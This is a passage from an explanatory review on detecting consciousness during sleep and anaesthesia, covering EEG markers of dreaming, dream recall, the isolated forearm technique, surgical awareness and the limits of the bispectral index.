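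In a third experiment, the researchers tried to predict reports from seven new volunteers. A computer monitored the electrodes over the hot zone during non-REM sleep and set off the alarm when slow and fast activity crossed preset thresholds. After discarding noisy recordings, the researchers had 62 awakenings. They had predicted an experience for 36 and were right about 33, and had predicted no experience for 26 and were right about 21. Overall, they were right 87% of the time.

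That figure applies to moments the computer selected, when activity had clearly shifted one way or the other. It does not measure how often the method would be right about a sleeper at a random moment, when activity might be in between. The people who collected and analysed the data also knew which condition each recording belonged to.

Researchers can use the same design with other measures. In *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, for example, they sent magnetic pulses into the cortex of six people in non-REM sleep before waking and questioning them.

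### Dreaming or remembering

Ruby (2020), in *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, objects that the hot-zone study compares people who remembered a dream with people who did not. Some in the second group may have dreamt and forgotten, so the signal might mark the ability to recall a dream on waking. *What about dreams?*, a 2022 review, also holds that such studies measure recall rather than dreaming.

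The part of the hot zone where the temporal and parietal lobes meet plays a role in memory. According to Ruby, it is more active, both asleep and awake, in people who often remember their dreams, and people with damage there may stop reporting dreams altogether. The damage could abolish either the dreams or the memory of them.

Siclari and colleagues respond by pointing to white dreams, in which people feel they had been dreaming but remember no content. These people also had less slow activity in the hot zone than people who reported no experience, and did not differ significantly from those who remembered content. The hot-zone signal therefore does not depend on remembering what a dream was about. But people with white dreams still remember having an experience. The comparison can't identify anyone who forgot even that, because they would report no experience.

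Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. Ruby finds inconsistent results across 14 earlier studies with the same design, and lists three later studies that partly agreed with the hot-zone study. Moctezuma, Molinas and Abe (2025), in *Unlocking Dreams and Dreamless Sleep*, call reduced slow activity the one consistent finding in this literature, but Stucky cites a review in which only about half of the studies found such a link.

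The strictest test so far is *The Dream Catcher experiment* (Wong, Noreika and colleagues, 2020). One team collected 54 one-minute recordings of non-REM sleep from nine people. Half the recordings were followed by a dream report and half by a report of dreamless sleep. A second team had to sort the recordings into these two groups without seeing the reports. In each of five rounds, the first team revealed a little more information, such as which recordings came from the same person. The second team never did significantly better than chance.

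Blinding matters here because an EEG recording has dozens of features, and people who know the answers can easily pick one that happens to fit. But with only 54 recordings, the sorters needed to get about 35 right before luck became an unlikely explanation, so they could easily have missed a weak signal. They also grouped the recordings by overall similarity, without first training on labelled examples.

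Sleepwalkers provide some support for the hot zone. Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, recorded episodes of sleepwalking and related disorders and interviewed people straight afterwards. People described an experience after 56% of episodes, said they had had one but couldn't recall it after 25%, and reported none after 19%. Before the reports of experience, the back of the brain was more active while large slow waves continued at the front. Siclari is one of the researchers, so this is not an independent check.

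Studying patients with brain damage could show whether dreaming needs the back of the brain. *Understanding conscious experiences during sleep* (Michalak, Picard-Deland and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to compare patients who stopped dreaming after a stroke there with patients who went on dreaming. The researchers screened 255 patients; 14 qualified and six finished.

### Pooling 2,643 awakenings

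Most of these studies include only a few dozen awakenings, so Wong and colleagues built the larger DREAM database. Its first release combined 20 datasets covering 2,643 awakenings from 505 people. Each entry contains at least 20 seconds of recording up to the moment of waking and a report sorted into one of the three standard classes. Some of the original studies noted only "recall" or "no recall", which grouped white dreams with reports of no experience.

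The team then tested how well EEG alone could distinguish "experience" from "no experience". They used six of the datasets, taking the last 30 seconds before each report from three electrodes at the front, middle and back of the right side of the head. They trained classifiers on part of the data and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits. The best classifier for non-REM sleep used signal strength in six frequency bands and had an AUC of 0.586. The best one for REM sleep used a set of 396 more elaborate signal features and had an AUC of 0.700.

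Given one sleeper of each kind, the non-REM classifier would therefore rank them correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Both results were reliably better than those the team got after shuffling the labels, so the recordings contain some information about what people will report, but far too little to judge an individual sleeper.

Even this small success may have little to do with experience itself. The non-REM classifier pooled N1, N2 and N3, and people in the database reported fewer experiences in deeper stages, so a classifier that detected only sleep depth would beat chance. The REM result avoids this problem because REM is a single stage, but it rests on only 51 reports of no experience.

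Experience may still leave a clear trace in the brain despite the low figures. Three electrodes give a blurred picture of a signal that may be local, and the six datasets came from different laboratories. Forgetting would also lower the AUC. Suppose a measure tracked experience perfectly, but half of the people who answered "no experience" had forgotten one. The measure would rank the two sleepers correctly in half of the pairs and give them tied scores in the other half, because both had had an experience. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC would be 0.75.

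The same arithmetic limits how much forgetting can explain. If a fraction f of the "no experience" answers come from sleepers who had an experience and forgot it, even a perfect measure has an AUC of 1 − f/2. An AUC of 0.586 for non-REM sleep would require f to be 0.83, or about five in six of those answers. The REM figure would require three in five. Some of the answers probably do come from forgetting, but it is hard to believe that forgetting explains the whole shortfall, so the EEG features themselves must be poor indicators.

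Moctezuma and colleagues reported a higher accuracy, above 85%, on one of the database's datasets, from 28 people. But 77% of the reports in that dataset were of one kind, so a program that always gave the more common answer would have been right 77% of the time. The researchers had also cut each recording into two-second pieces, and pieces from the same awakening may have ended up in both the training and the test data, which could have inflated the accuracy. A useful detector would have to work on new people, and the program performed poorly when they tested it on each sleeper after training it on the others.

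Other features of the EEG have been no better at distinguishing dream reports from no-dream reports. *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* lists two sleep studies and one propofol sedation study in which the variety of EEG patterns did not differ between the two kinds of report.

### What hides behind "nothing"

In *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*, Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues (2026) examined the blank reports more closely. They woke 44 adults from N2 sleep a total of 1,024 times, over four nights each. They waited for five minutes of steady N2 before each alarm and avoided the ten minutes after a REM period so that people would not report a leftover REM dream. The answers were similar to those in the 2013 study, with 42% describing an experience, 36% reporting a white dream and 22% reporting no experience.

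People in the last group were then asked whether they had felt a bare sense of presence, such as being alive or time passing, with no other content. On average, each person said yes in half of the cases where they had first reported no experience. A direct question may tempt a half-awake person to agree, so the true share could be lower. But the usual three-way sorting would have counted all of these sleepers as unconscious.

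The researchers also asked how deeply people felt they had slept. Ratings were highest after dreams and complete blanks, and lowest after the bare sense of presence. People who remembered long, vivid, bizarre and emotional dreams felt they had slept more deeply, while those who remembered thought-like experiences felt they had slept more lightly. Among people who reported white dreams, those who believed they had forgotten something rich rated their sleep as deeper than those who didn't.

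Slow activity in the EEG weakened steadily through the night, which normally indicates lighter sleep, and from about three in the morning people also felt less sleepy on waking. Yet they rated their sleep as deeper and deeper, and their dreams became more immersive. Michalak and colleagues suggest that absorbing dreams help to maintain the feeling of deep sleep, but they did not alter anyone's dreams, so the study doesn't show whether the dreams were the cause. The feeling of having slept deeply is therefore a bad guide to whether someone was unconscious, since people can have it after either a vivid dream or a complete blank.

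### Are dreams experiences at all?

All of this assumes that a waking report can be true or false of something that happened during sleep. The American philosopher Norman Malcolm denied this in *Dreaming* (1959). He argued that only a person's report establishes that they had a dream, because nobody can compare the report with the dream itself. In his view, it therefore makes no sense to ask when during the night the dream took place or whether the sleeper described it accurately. He also held that someone who judges, feels or perceives anything cannot be sound asleep. He thought that scientists who used eye movements to decide whether a person had dreamt would be giving the word "dream" a new meaning.

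Malcolm's argument depends on the principle that a claim means nothing if nobody could check it directly. But we make sensible claims about past events that nobody can revisit, because those claims explain the evidence we have. Siclari and colleagues defend dream reports on the same grounds, arguing that experiences during sleep are the best available explanation of what people say when they wake, provided the experimenters ask promptly and in the same way each time.

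In *Are Dreams Experiences?* (1976), Daniel Dennett offered a rival explanation of dream reports. The brain may compose the story of a dream without any consciousness and store it in memory, so that the person wakes and seems to remember an experience that never happened. Dennett described a dream in which he searched at length for a neighbour's goat, found it and heard it bleat, and the bleat merged with the buzz of an alarm clock he had not used for months. The long search seemed to have been leading up to a sound that had only just started. He did not insist that dreams come about this way, but he thought that reports alone could not rule it out.

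Brain recordings made before waking do not rule out Dennett's proposal either. If the brain composes a scene with a face in it unconsciously, the face area may well be active. Dement and Kleitman woke people after either five or fifteen minutes of REM sleep, and most of them could tell which it had been. People are therefore unlikely to invent everything as they wake up, but a brain with more time could also have unconsciously composed a longer story. To answer Dennett, researchers needed dreamers to communicate while they were still dreaming.

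### Signals from inside a dream

Lucid dreamers can sometimes signal from within a dream. In REM sleep most muscles are limp, but the eyes can still move and the hands can still twitch slightly. In 1981 Stephen LaBerge and his colleagues at Stanford published a study in which volunteers agreed on a signal before going to sleep, such as a series of eye movements or fist clenches, and made it when they realised that they were dreaming. LaBerge, who was one of the volunteers, signalled his initials in Morse code by clenching his left fist for dots and his right for dashes. The recordings showed the signals during REM sleep, and when the volunteers woke, they described making them.

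A sleeper could in principle give a rehearsed signal automatically, but correct answers to unexpected questions are harder to explain that way. *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Appel and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 36 people in four countries. Once a sleeper had signalled that they were dreaming, the experimenters asked simple sums or yes-or-no questions, for instance by speaking softly. One dreamer, asked for eight minus six, answered by moving his eyes from left to right twice. Others answered with their facial muscles. Of the 158 questions asked, 29 got correct answers, which came from six of the 36 people. Another five got wrong answers, 28 got unclear answers, and 96 got no reply.

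These dreamers worked out eight minus six while their brain, eyes and muscles showed REM sleep. They could not have stored the answer before hearing the question, so Dennett's account does not fit such cases. A sceptic could still say that unconscious processes did the sums, but could say the same about a person who answers while awake. Malcolm might have replied that the dreamers were not sound asleep. But if anyone who can reply counts as not sound asleep, his claim is true by definition and we learn nothing from it about people in REM sleep.

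Few people can do this, and knowing that one is dreaming may involve parts of the brain that ordinary dreams don't. It is reasonable to infer that the result also applies to ordinary REM dreams, because people describe both kinds of dream in much the same way on waking. Extending it to the fragmentary thoughts that people report from N2 or N3 requires a larger inference.

The signals cannot confirm reports of having experienced nothing. The sleepers did not answer most of the questions, even though they had just shown that they were dreaming, so silence cannot confirm such reports either.

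## Responses and dreams under anaesthetic drugs

Sleepers can describe a dream within seconds of waking, but surgical patients usually come round slowly, and many anaesthetics stop the brain from storing new memories. Another drug often paralyses the patient's muscles during the operation. A patient may therefore have an experience that they cannot signal at the time or recall afterwards.

Bonhomme, Staquet and colleagues (2019), in *General Anesthesia*, distinguish three states patients may be in during an operation. The table shows what an anaesthetist could learn in each case by asking the patient to squeeze a hand during the operation and by asking afterwards what they remember.

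| State during the operation | Squeezes a hand when asked | Account afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | No | Nothing |
| Dreaming, cut off from the room | No | A dream, or nothing |
| Aware of the room | Yes, if the muscles work | The operation, or more often nothing |

A patient who remembers nothing could have been in any of the three states. A few patients remember a great deal. *A 7-Year Retrospective Multisource Analysis on the Incidence of Anesthesia Awareness* (Cascella, Viscardi and colleagues, 2016) describes a 25-year-old woman who had her thyroid removed at a hospital in Naples. The device that supplied the anaesthetic gas was not properly attached, and the anaesthetist took about five minutes to correct this. The next day she told her surgeon that she had felt pain and suffocation and had been unable to move, but had heard nothing.

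### What the drugs do

Propofol, the drug anaesthetists now inject most often to start an anaesthetic, strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory signal, so brain cells fire less readily. Bonhomme and colleagues report that it disrupts communication between the frontal and parietal parts of the cortex, and between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The drug largely spares the networks that first process sights and sounds, so a voice may still reach the auditory cortex of someone who does not react to it.

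Dexmedetomidine reduces the release of noradrenaline, a chemical that keeps the brain alert. According to *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* (Valli, Radek and colleagues, 2023), dexmedetomidine and propofol both act on the brain's own sleep-promoting pathways, but dexmedetomidine produces an EEG closer to natural sleep. Light doses of dexmedetomidine produce the spindles of N2 sleep, and heavier doses produce strong delta waves like those of N3.

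Ketamine and the gas xenon both mainly block the NMDA receptor, through which brain cells excite one another. But xenon increases slow brain activity and reduces fast activity, whereas ketamine increases both and leaves the brain's networks reorganised but highly connected. People often describe vivid dreams after ketamine, so an anaesthetist cannot predict whether a patient will dream just from knowing which receptor a drug blocks.

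### When someone counts as unresponsive

Anaesthetists score responsiveness on scales such as the Ramsay Sedation Scale, where 2 means calm and cooperative, 5 means a sluggish reaction to a loud noise or a tap on the forehead, and 6 means no reaction. On the Observer's Assessment of Alertness/Sedation, lower scores mean less responsiveness. Someone who answers readily to their name scores 5, and someone who reacts only to prodding or to nothing gets a low score. In *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026) accepted a Ramsay score of 5 or more, or an Observer's Assessment score of 2 or less, as a sign of unresponsiveness, so a person who stirs when someone shakes their shoulder can count as unresponsive.

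Valli and colleagues set a harder test. Volunteers heard ten sentences through headphones, half of which ended in a word that did not fit. They squeezed one handle if a sentence made sense and another if it didn't, and the researchers called them unresponsive if they answered none of the ten. But when the researchers called each volunteer by name and nudged his shoulder, 29 of the 39 came round, although they were still receiving the drug at the same rate. Many had probably been too drowsy to follow the sentences or to bother with the handles.

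### Leaving one hand free

Once a muscle relaxant has taken effect, even a fully alert patient cannot squeeze a hand. Anaesthetists used to rely on signs of awareness such as a racing heart or tears, but Pandit and Nimmo describe these as unreliable in *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, a British inquiry into awareness during anaesthesia. In 1993, the anaesthetist Ian Russell found that most episodes of wakefulness came with no rise in heart rate or blood pressure and no sweating or tears.

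In 1977 Michael Tunstall described the isolated forearm technique, which keeps one hand able to move during a caesarean section. Anaesthetists often gave low doses of anaesthetic for this operation to protect the baby. After giving the anaesthetic, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff round one arm until it stops blood from flowing into the arm below it, then injects a muscle relaxant into a vein elsewhere. The relaxant travels in the blood, so it paralyses the rest of the body but does not reach that hand. The anaesthetist then asks the patient to squeeze. If the hand moves, the anaesthetist gives a different command to check that the patient understood. The patient can then squeeze to answer questions, such as whether they are in pain.

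Russell adapted the method for longer operations. After about 20 minutes little of the relaxant is still circulating, so the anaesthetist can deflate the cuff and reinflate it before each top-up. A nerve stimulator at the elbow shows whether the hand's muscles still work. Without that check, an anaesthetist could mistake a paralysed hand for an unresponsive patient.

Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, used the technique on 260 adults at six sites, just after the anaesthetist had put a breathing tube down the windpipe. The tube is a strong stimulus, and the injection that sent the patient to sleep may already be wearing off. Twelve patients (4.6%) responded, and five of them signalled pain with a second squeeze. The responders were younger, with an average age of 39 compared with 51 for the others. A later international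 study tested only people aged 18 to 40, and 37 of 338 (11%) responded, including 13% of the women and 6% of the men.

Older studies gave much higher figures. *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies and found that 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) had responded at some point. Without the 260 patients from Sanders and colleagues, the figure would be 44%. But 16 of the 34 combinations of drugs and doses in the pooled studies were light by the reviewers' standards, and many of the patients were having caesareans. The reviewers also rated the studies' quality as low. The 4.6% is therefore a better guide to ordinary practice, while the 44% shows what can happen under light anaesthesia. Even 4.6% may be too low, because Sanders and colleagues did not count unclear responses or test patients during the rest of the operation.

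### What patients remember

Most estimates of awareness during surgery come from interviews. Brice, Hetherington and Utting published the original version of the standard interview in 1970. In the version researchers now use, the interviewer asks patients what they last remember before going to sleep, what they first remember on waking, whether they remember anything in between, whether they dreamt, and what the worst thing about the operation was.

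Some memories surface only after days or weeks, so researchers often repeat the interview. For *Incidence, Associated Factors, and Behavioral Consequences of Intraoperative Awareness and Dreams*, interviewers questioned patients before they left the recovery room, then telephoned them on the seventh and thirtieth days.

The share of patients who appear to have been aware depends heavily on how researchers look for them.

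| How researchers looked for awareness | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Waited for patients to report it (British audit) | 1 in 19,600, or 0.005% |
| Interviewed patients after the operation (the largest studies) | 0.1–0.4% |
| Asked for a squeeze just after intubation | 4.6% |
| Did the same with patients aged 18 to 40 | 11% |

Patients may not mention an experience unless someone asks, which probably explains much of the gap between the first two rows. Forgetting probably explains much of the gap between the second and third. The rows come from different groups of patients, but Sanders and colleagues could compare responses and memories in the same people. They questioned 253 of their 260 patients after surgery, and none remembered anything from the operation. At least five of the twelve responders were among those 253, so some patients responded but later remembered nothing.

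Sleepers rarely give any sign while they are dreaming, so researchers have to infer that people forget their dreams. The forearm technique lets patients under anaesthetic drugs give such a sign. In one of Russell's studies, 23 of 32 patients given the sedative midazolam and the painkiller alfentanil responded during the operation, but only three remembered it. He called the drug combination "general amnesia" instead of general anaesthesia.

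### What a squeeze proves

A patient who squeezes once on request and then correctly follows a different command gives the same evidence of consciousness that doctors accept at the bedside. A single squeeze is weaker evidence because it could be a twitch. In the study of younger patients, researchers read each patient a command and a nonsense statement. Thirteen patients responded only to the command and four only to the nonsense, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The four may have twitched by chance, or they may have heard a voice and guessed that they were being asked to squeeze.

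What responding patients feel is less clear, and Pandit, Russell and Wang disagree about it in a published debate. Patients who respond to a command seldom move the free hand unprompted, although someone in distress would be expected to. Pandit takes this to mean that some patients can hear a voice while the surgery hardly affects them, a state he calls dysanaesthesia. He regards it as acceptable during an operation and proposes grading responses on a scale. Russell and Wang reply that the technique limits what patients can do, and that anaesthetists who explain responses away may leave patients awake.

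Russell and Wang's policy seems safer. Someone who wakes up paralysed may not know that one hand still works, so a lack of spontaneous movement is poor evidence that they are calm. The five patients who signalled pain to Sanders and colleagues don't fit Pandit's description either, though the other seven responders might.

The lack of a squeeze is weaker evidence than a squeeze because, as Linassi and colleagues point out, a patient may hear the request but be too weak to grip, especially with the non-dominant hand. In a test of 100 unparalysed patients having urological surgery, 24 moved during the operation but none moved when told to. Movement during surgery is often a reflex, and a patient can hear a command without obeying it.

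The technique is still rare. Pandit and Nimmo report that only 14 of more than 8,500 senior anaesthetists in Britain ever used it, and *Making brain monitoring routine* notes that no country uses it routinely. Some anaesthetists find it distracting or doubt its value, and most rely on dosage, sometimes with a monitor that estimates the depth of anaesthesia from the EEG.

### Counting dreams

Patients are much more likely to remember a dream than the operation. Sikka and colleagues gathered 157 studies of dreaming under anaesthesia, published between 1921 and 2024 and covering 87,866 people. In the large clinical trials, typically 3–8% of patients recalled a dream. In experiments with volunteers, the figure was often 40–80%. Recall rates varied widely for each drug.

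| Drug | Dream recall among patients | Dream recall among volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 0–95% | 44–100% |
| Propofol | 0–64% | 0–77% |
| Dexmedetomidine | 3–41% | 36–93% |
| Xenon | – | 0–70% |

The zeros for propofol and xenon in the last column come from an experiment that combined anaesthesia with magnetic stimulation of the brain and tested only six people on each drug. All six people given ketamine reported dreams.

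Most of the dreams were pleasant and were about ordinary things such as family, work and holidays. Ketamine dreams were often stranger, with sensations of floating or of leaving the body. People who often remembered their dreams at home were also more likely to remember one from anaesthesia. Sikka and colleagues found little evidence that dreams are a warning of awareness, since patients who reported dreams did not generally report more awareness than other patients.

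Researchers also distinguish dreaming from awareness in different ways, and only 13 of the 141 clinical studies defined dreaming. If a patient dreams about a conversation while the surgeons are talking, some researchers would call this a dream and others a "near-miss" of awareness. The patient may not know whether the voices came from the room.

### Why patients recall so few dreams

Sikka and colleagues think that most of the gap between clinical trials and experiments comes from fragile memories. A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 60% of people dream in both settings, and that every 20 minutes half of those who still remember their dream forget it. If interviewed on waking, 60% would report a dream, but an hour later only 7.5% would, which is within the range of the large trials.

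Two studies compared interviews immediately after the removal of the breathing tube with interviews in the recovery room, and both found more reports of dreams in the earlier interviews. Three others found no effect of timing, but all of their interviews took place within eight minutes. In studies cited by Valli and colleagues, 22–28% of surgical patients questioned straight after general anaesthesia without ketamine remembered dreaming.

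Asking patients promptly may therefore raise the share who report dreams from 3–8% to about a quarter, but volunteers still report them more often. Volunteers usually receive a single drug at doses closer to sedation than to surgical anaesthesia, whereas patients get a mixture that may include other drugs that impair memory. Volunteers also wake in quieter surroundings, without pain, and know that the researchers are interested in dreams. Some of the remaining gap could come from differences in how often people dream, not only in how well they remember.

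### Waking people while the drug is flowing

Memories may fade during recovery, so researchers can try to wake people before the drug wears off. Radek, Kallionpää and colleagues (2018) did this in *Dreaming and awareness during dexmedetomidine- and propofol-induced unresponsiveness* with 47 healthy volunteers, 23 on dexmedetomidine and 24 on propofol. They increased the dose in steps until a volunteer stopped responding, then tried to wake them for an interview without changing the dose. If the volunteer became unresponsive again, they repeated the procedure. Finally, they raised the drug concentration by half, stopped the drug and interviewed the volunteer on recovery.

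The researchers carried out 93 interviews. Volunteers described experiences from the unresponsive period in 90% of interviews after dexmedetomidine and 74% after propofol. Dreams were by far the most common content. The few reports of awareness of the room were linked to brief arousals.

These figures cover only people who could talk, not everyone who received the drug. On the first attempt, 18 of the 23 volunteers on dexmedetomidine woke, but 10 of the 24 on propofol did. Those who did not wake may have been more deeply affected. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* reports that none of the unresponsive volunteers on a form of ketamine could give an interview just after the infusion ended, because the drug was still affecting them.

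The dreams may also have happened outside the period researchers wanted to study. *Disruption of thalamic functional connectivity is a neural correlate of dexmedetomidine-induced unconsciousness* raises this objection to an earlier experiment of the same kind. Because the dose rises gradually, volunteers spend time lightly sedated, and they could have had their experiences then or while waking up.

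Radek and colleagues partly answer the objection that the dreams occur only during the slow return to wakefulness. Volunteers reported experiences about as often when woken during the infusion as after recovery from the highest dose. If the objection were right, one would expect more reports after recovery. However, even a sudden awakening takes some seconds, which could be long enough for a short dream. The question is unresolved for surgical patients, because hardly any studies wake them during the anaesthetic.

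In the 2023 study, Valli and colleagues repeated the procedure with 39 men and interviewed most of them again after non-REM sleep. The men described specific content in 70% of 76 interviews after sedation and 64% of 73 after sleep. They reported only white dreams in another 9% and 7%, respectively. Because the same people took part in both experiments, differences in how well people recall dreams cannot explain the similarity. Men with more of the drug in their blood were harder to rouse, but they were no less likely to report an experience once awake.

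### Missing reports and mistaken ones

In 21% of the interviews after sedation in the same study, participants reported no memory of any experience. As with sleepers who report nothing, Valli and colleagues do not treat these answers as evidence of unconsciousness.

Radek and colleagues played emotional sounds while the volunteers were unresponsive, and nobody mentioned any of them in the interviews. In a later recognition test, the dexmedetomidine group recognised 42% of the sounds and the propofol group 15%. The volunteers had apparently kept some trace of sounds that they could not recall unprompted. They may not have heard the sounds consciously, though, since Bonhomme and colleagues accept that the brain may store information even in someone who is unconscious.

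Volunteers also sometimes changed their answers. As soon as each man in the 2023 study came round, the researchers asked whether he had dreamt. They then ran a brain scan and held the full interview about seven and a half minutes later, or later still after the highest dose. Five times, a man who had first said yes could no longer recall any content. Nine times, a man who had been unsure described a dream. Fifteen times, a man who had said no described experiences connected with the laboratory. Some of these men may not have thought of a vague impression of the scanner as a dream.

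The first group had probably forgotten, but the other two are harder to explain. A man who needed time to collect his thoughts might have retrieved a real memory. Or he might have fallen asleep in the scanner after coming round, had a short dream, and thought it happened before he came round. The men were still receiving the drug during the first interviews, so they were judging the timing of their experiences while sedated.

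The interview questions can add to the problem. The interviewer asked the men directly whether they had experienced anything related to the room, and 89% of the reports with content included something from the research setting. One man reported that his girlfriend sat beside him on the bed in the scanner room and discussed their holiday. He had seen the room before the drug took effect, so he could have built the scene from memory, but someone who faintly sensed the room while sedated might give the same report.

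In three studies, patients were also more likely to report dreams if staff had encouraged them before the anaesthetic to imagine a favourite place. Sikka and colleagues also describe their own recent trial, which combined such encouragement with propofol, a gentle awakening and immediate questions, and in which 93% of patients recalled a dream. The procedure may preserve memories that other patients lose, cause dreams, or lead drowsy people to report as a dream the scene that staff had just asked them to picture.

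The 70% of interviews that included a reported experience could be an underestimate, because patients forget experiences, or an overestimate, because they misdate experiences or report ones that were suggested to them. Nobody knows which error is larger. The forearm technique can't show which, because although it can reveal that a patient was aware of the room and later forgot, a patient absorbed in a dream does not hear the request to squeeze.

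## Reading awareness from ongoing brain activity

An EEG can record brain activity during surgery even if the patient is paralysed and will later forget the operation. Anaesthetists and researchers have therefore tried to reduce the recording to one number that shows how conscious someone is. The monitor that anaesthetists use most displays a commercial score called the bispectral index. Researchers often use Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns in the signal. Both numbers usually fall when people stop responding, but an unresponsive person may be dreaming.

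### From waking to a flat trace

*Thalamic T-Type Calcium Channels as Targets for Hypnotics and General Anesthetics* describes a fairly regular order of EEG changes caused by propofol and other drugs that strengthen the inhibitory signal GABA. A small dose at first speeds up the EEG, increasing beta activity, and the person may become excited instead of drowsy. In light anaesthesia, beta activity declines and alpha waves dominate. In deeper anaesthesia, alpha and delta waves are both strong, and the recording resembles deep sleep. A still larger dose produces burst suppression, in which short bursts of activity interrupt an almost flat trace, and eventually the trace stays flat.

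*Tensor decomposition reveals discrete cortical reorganization under graded propofol anesthesia* compared the EEG of 17 people while they were awake and at four rising concentrations of propofol, and found that the mix of frequencies shifted progressively. But people reach a given state at different concentrations. Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015), in *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, analysed recordings from seven volunteers who had stopped responding to commands. The propofol in their blood averaged 3.9 micrograms per millilitre, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so a concentration that left one volunteer unresponsive might have left another able to answer. This is why anaesthetists want to measure brain activity as well as the dose.

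### The bispectral index

Aspect Medical Systems introduced the bispectral index in 1992. A sensor on the forehead records the EEG, and a monitor displays a number from 0 to 100, with lower numbers meaning deeper anaesthesia. The manufacturer has never published the whole formula, but *Monitoring the Depth of Anaesthesia* describes several of its components. One is the share of the last minute in which the EEG was almost flat. Another compares the power of fast activity (30–47 hertz) with that of slower activity (11–20 hertz). A third, which gives the index its name, comes from bispectral analysis, which tests whether waves of different frequencies are synchronised.

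Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm*, tried to work out the rest of the algorithm from the monitor's output during 5,427 operations in Seoul. The number of readings changed abruptly at values of 41, 61 and 78, which they took as points where the monitor switched formulas. They added a boundary at 21 that earlier researchers had found, then searched for the features that best predicted which range a reading would fall into.

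| Index | State it should indicate | Features that put a reading there |
|---|---|---|
| 78–98 | Awake | Activity above 20 hertz or a strong muscle signal, with plenty of power at 30–47 hertz |
| 61–78 | Sedated | The same, with much less power at 30–47 hertz than at 11–20 hertz |
| 41–61 | Adequately anaesthetised | Little activity above 20 hertz and a weak muscle signal |
| 21–41 | Profoundly anaesthetised | Little activity above 15 hertz, or short flat stretches |
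| 0–21 | Almost no cortical activity | A flat trace for more than half of the last minute |

In the lowest range, the index is about 42 minus 0.42 for each per cent of the last minute in which the trace was flat, so a trace that is flat 60% of the time scores 17 and a completely flat one scores 0. Across all ranges, the reconstructed formula typically came within about 4 points of the monitor's reading.

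Muscle activity had a surprisingly large influence. The forehead muscles lie under the sensor, and their electrical signals overlap with fast brain activity. In the reconstruction, a strong muscle signal was enough to put a patient in the range for sedation or waking. Between 41 and 61, each extra decibel of muscle signal added almost one point.

The index also started out as a predictor of movement. According to Lee and colleagues, the 1992 version estimated whether a patient would move at the surgeon's first cut. Such movement is often a reflex, so it is a poor sign of what the patient feels. The manufacturer has since adjusted the formula several times.

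### Trials in operating theatres

Three large trials tested whether watching the index reduces awareness during surgery. All three enrolled patients at higher than usual risk of awareness, and interviewers asked them afterwards what they remembered. In the B-Aware trial (2004), Paul Myles and colleagues compared aiming for an index between 40 and 60 with routine care. In the B-Unaware trial (2008) and the BAG-RECALL trial (2011), Michael Avidan and colleagues used a tougher comparison, in which anaesthetists had an alarm that sounded when the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath left a set range.

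| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Aware, index group | Aware, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Aware | 2,463 | Routine care | 2 | 11 |
| B-Unaware | 1,941 | Gas alarm | 2 | 2 |
| BAG-RECALL | 5,713 | Gas alarm | 7 | 2 |

Monitoring in B-Aware prevented about one case of awareness for every 140 patients. The benefit disappeared in two later trials, in which anaesthetists in the comparison group had an alarm based on the measured level of anaesthetic gas. BAG-RECALL found seven cases with brain monitoring and two with the gas alarm. That difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that brain monitoring works better than measuring the gas. The alarm works only for inhaled anaesthetics, so the two later trials don't show whether the index helps patients who receive propofol through a drip.

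B-Unaware recorded the index in both groups, including the four patients who were definitely aware. Only one of the four had a reading above 60, the usual warning level. The other three remembered being aware during surgery, although their readings never rose above it.

These trials also counted only the patients who remembered being aware. Since most patients who squeeze a hand during surgery later remember nothing, a monitor could miss many aware patients without affecting the results.

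### Awake with a low score

A muscle relaxant given without an anaesthetic leaves a person fully conscious but unable to move. *Suxamethonium induces a prompt increase in the bispectral index* cites an experiment by Messner and colleagues, who gave the relaxant suxamethonium to three awake volunteers and found that their bispectral index fell. Schuller and colleagues (2015) repeated the test with ten volunteers and two relaxants. The index fell as low as 44, within the range that anaesthetists aim for during surgery, and recovered only when the volunteers could move again.

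The volunteers' consciousness had not changed. Their forehead muscles had gone quiet, which removed much of the fast activity that the monitor treats as a sign of waking. Paralysis can also lower the score of a patient who wakes up during an operation, which is the situation anaesthetists most want the monitor to detect.

Muscle activity can also raise the index. Suxamethonium makes muscles twitch before it paralyses them, and anaesthetists saw the index jump during the twitching in patients who had just received an anaesthetic. Lee and colleagues show a case in which returning muscle activity drove the index above 60 during an operation. An anaesthetist who trusted the number might have given more anaesthetic unnecessarily. Lee and colleagues also list pacemakers, warm-air blankets, low body temperature and low blood sugar among the things that can distort the reading.

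Ketamine causes a different kind of error because it increases fast brain activity. The index can stay high, or even rise, in a patient who no longer responds. Textbooks treat this as a misreading because the patient is ready for surgery, but people often dream vividly on ketamine. A high score may therefore correctly indicate that the patient is having experiences while wrongly suggesting that they can feel the surgery. A single scale from 0 to 100 cannot distinguish the two. Bonhomme and colleagues conclude that indices of this kind cannot reliably separate unconsciousness, dreaming and awareness of the room.

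### Counting patterns

Unlike the bispectral index, Lempel–Ziv complexity has a published algorithm. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv proposed the underlying count in 1976 to measure the complexity of a sequence of symbols, and related methods now compress computer files. A repetitive recording compresses well and scores low.

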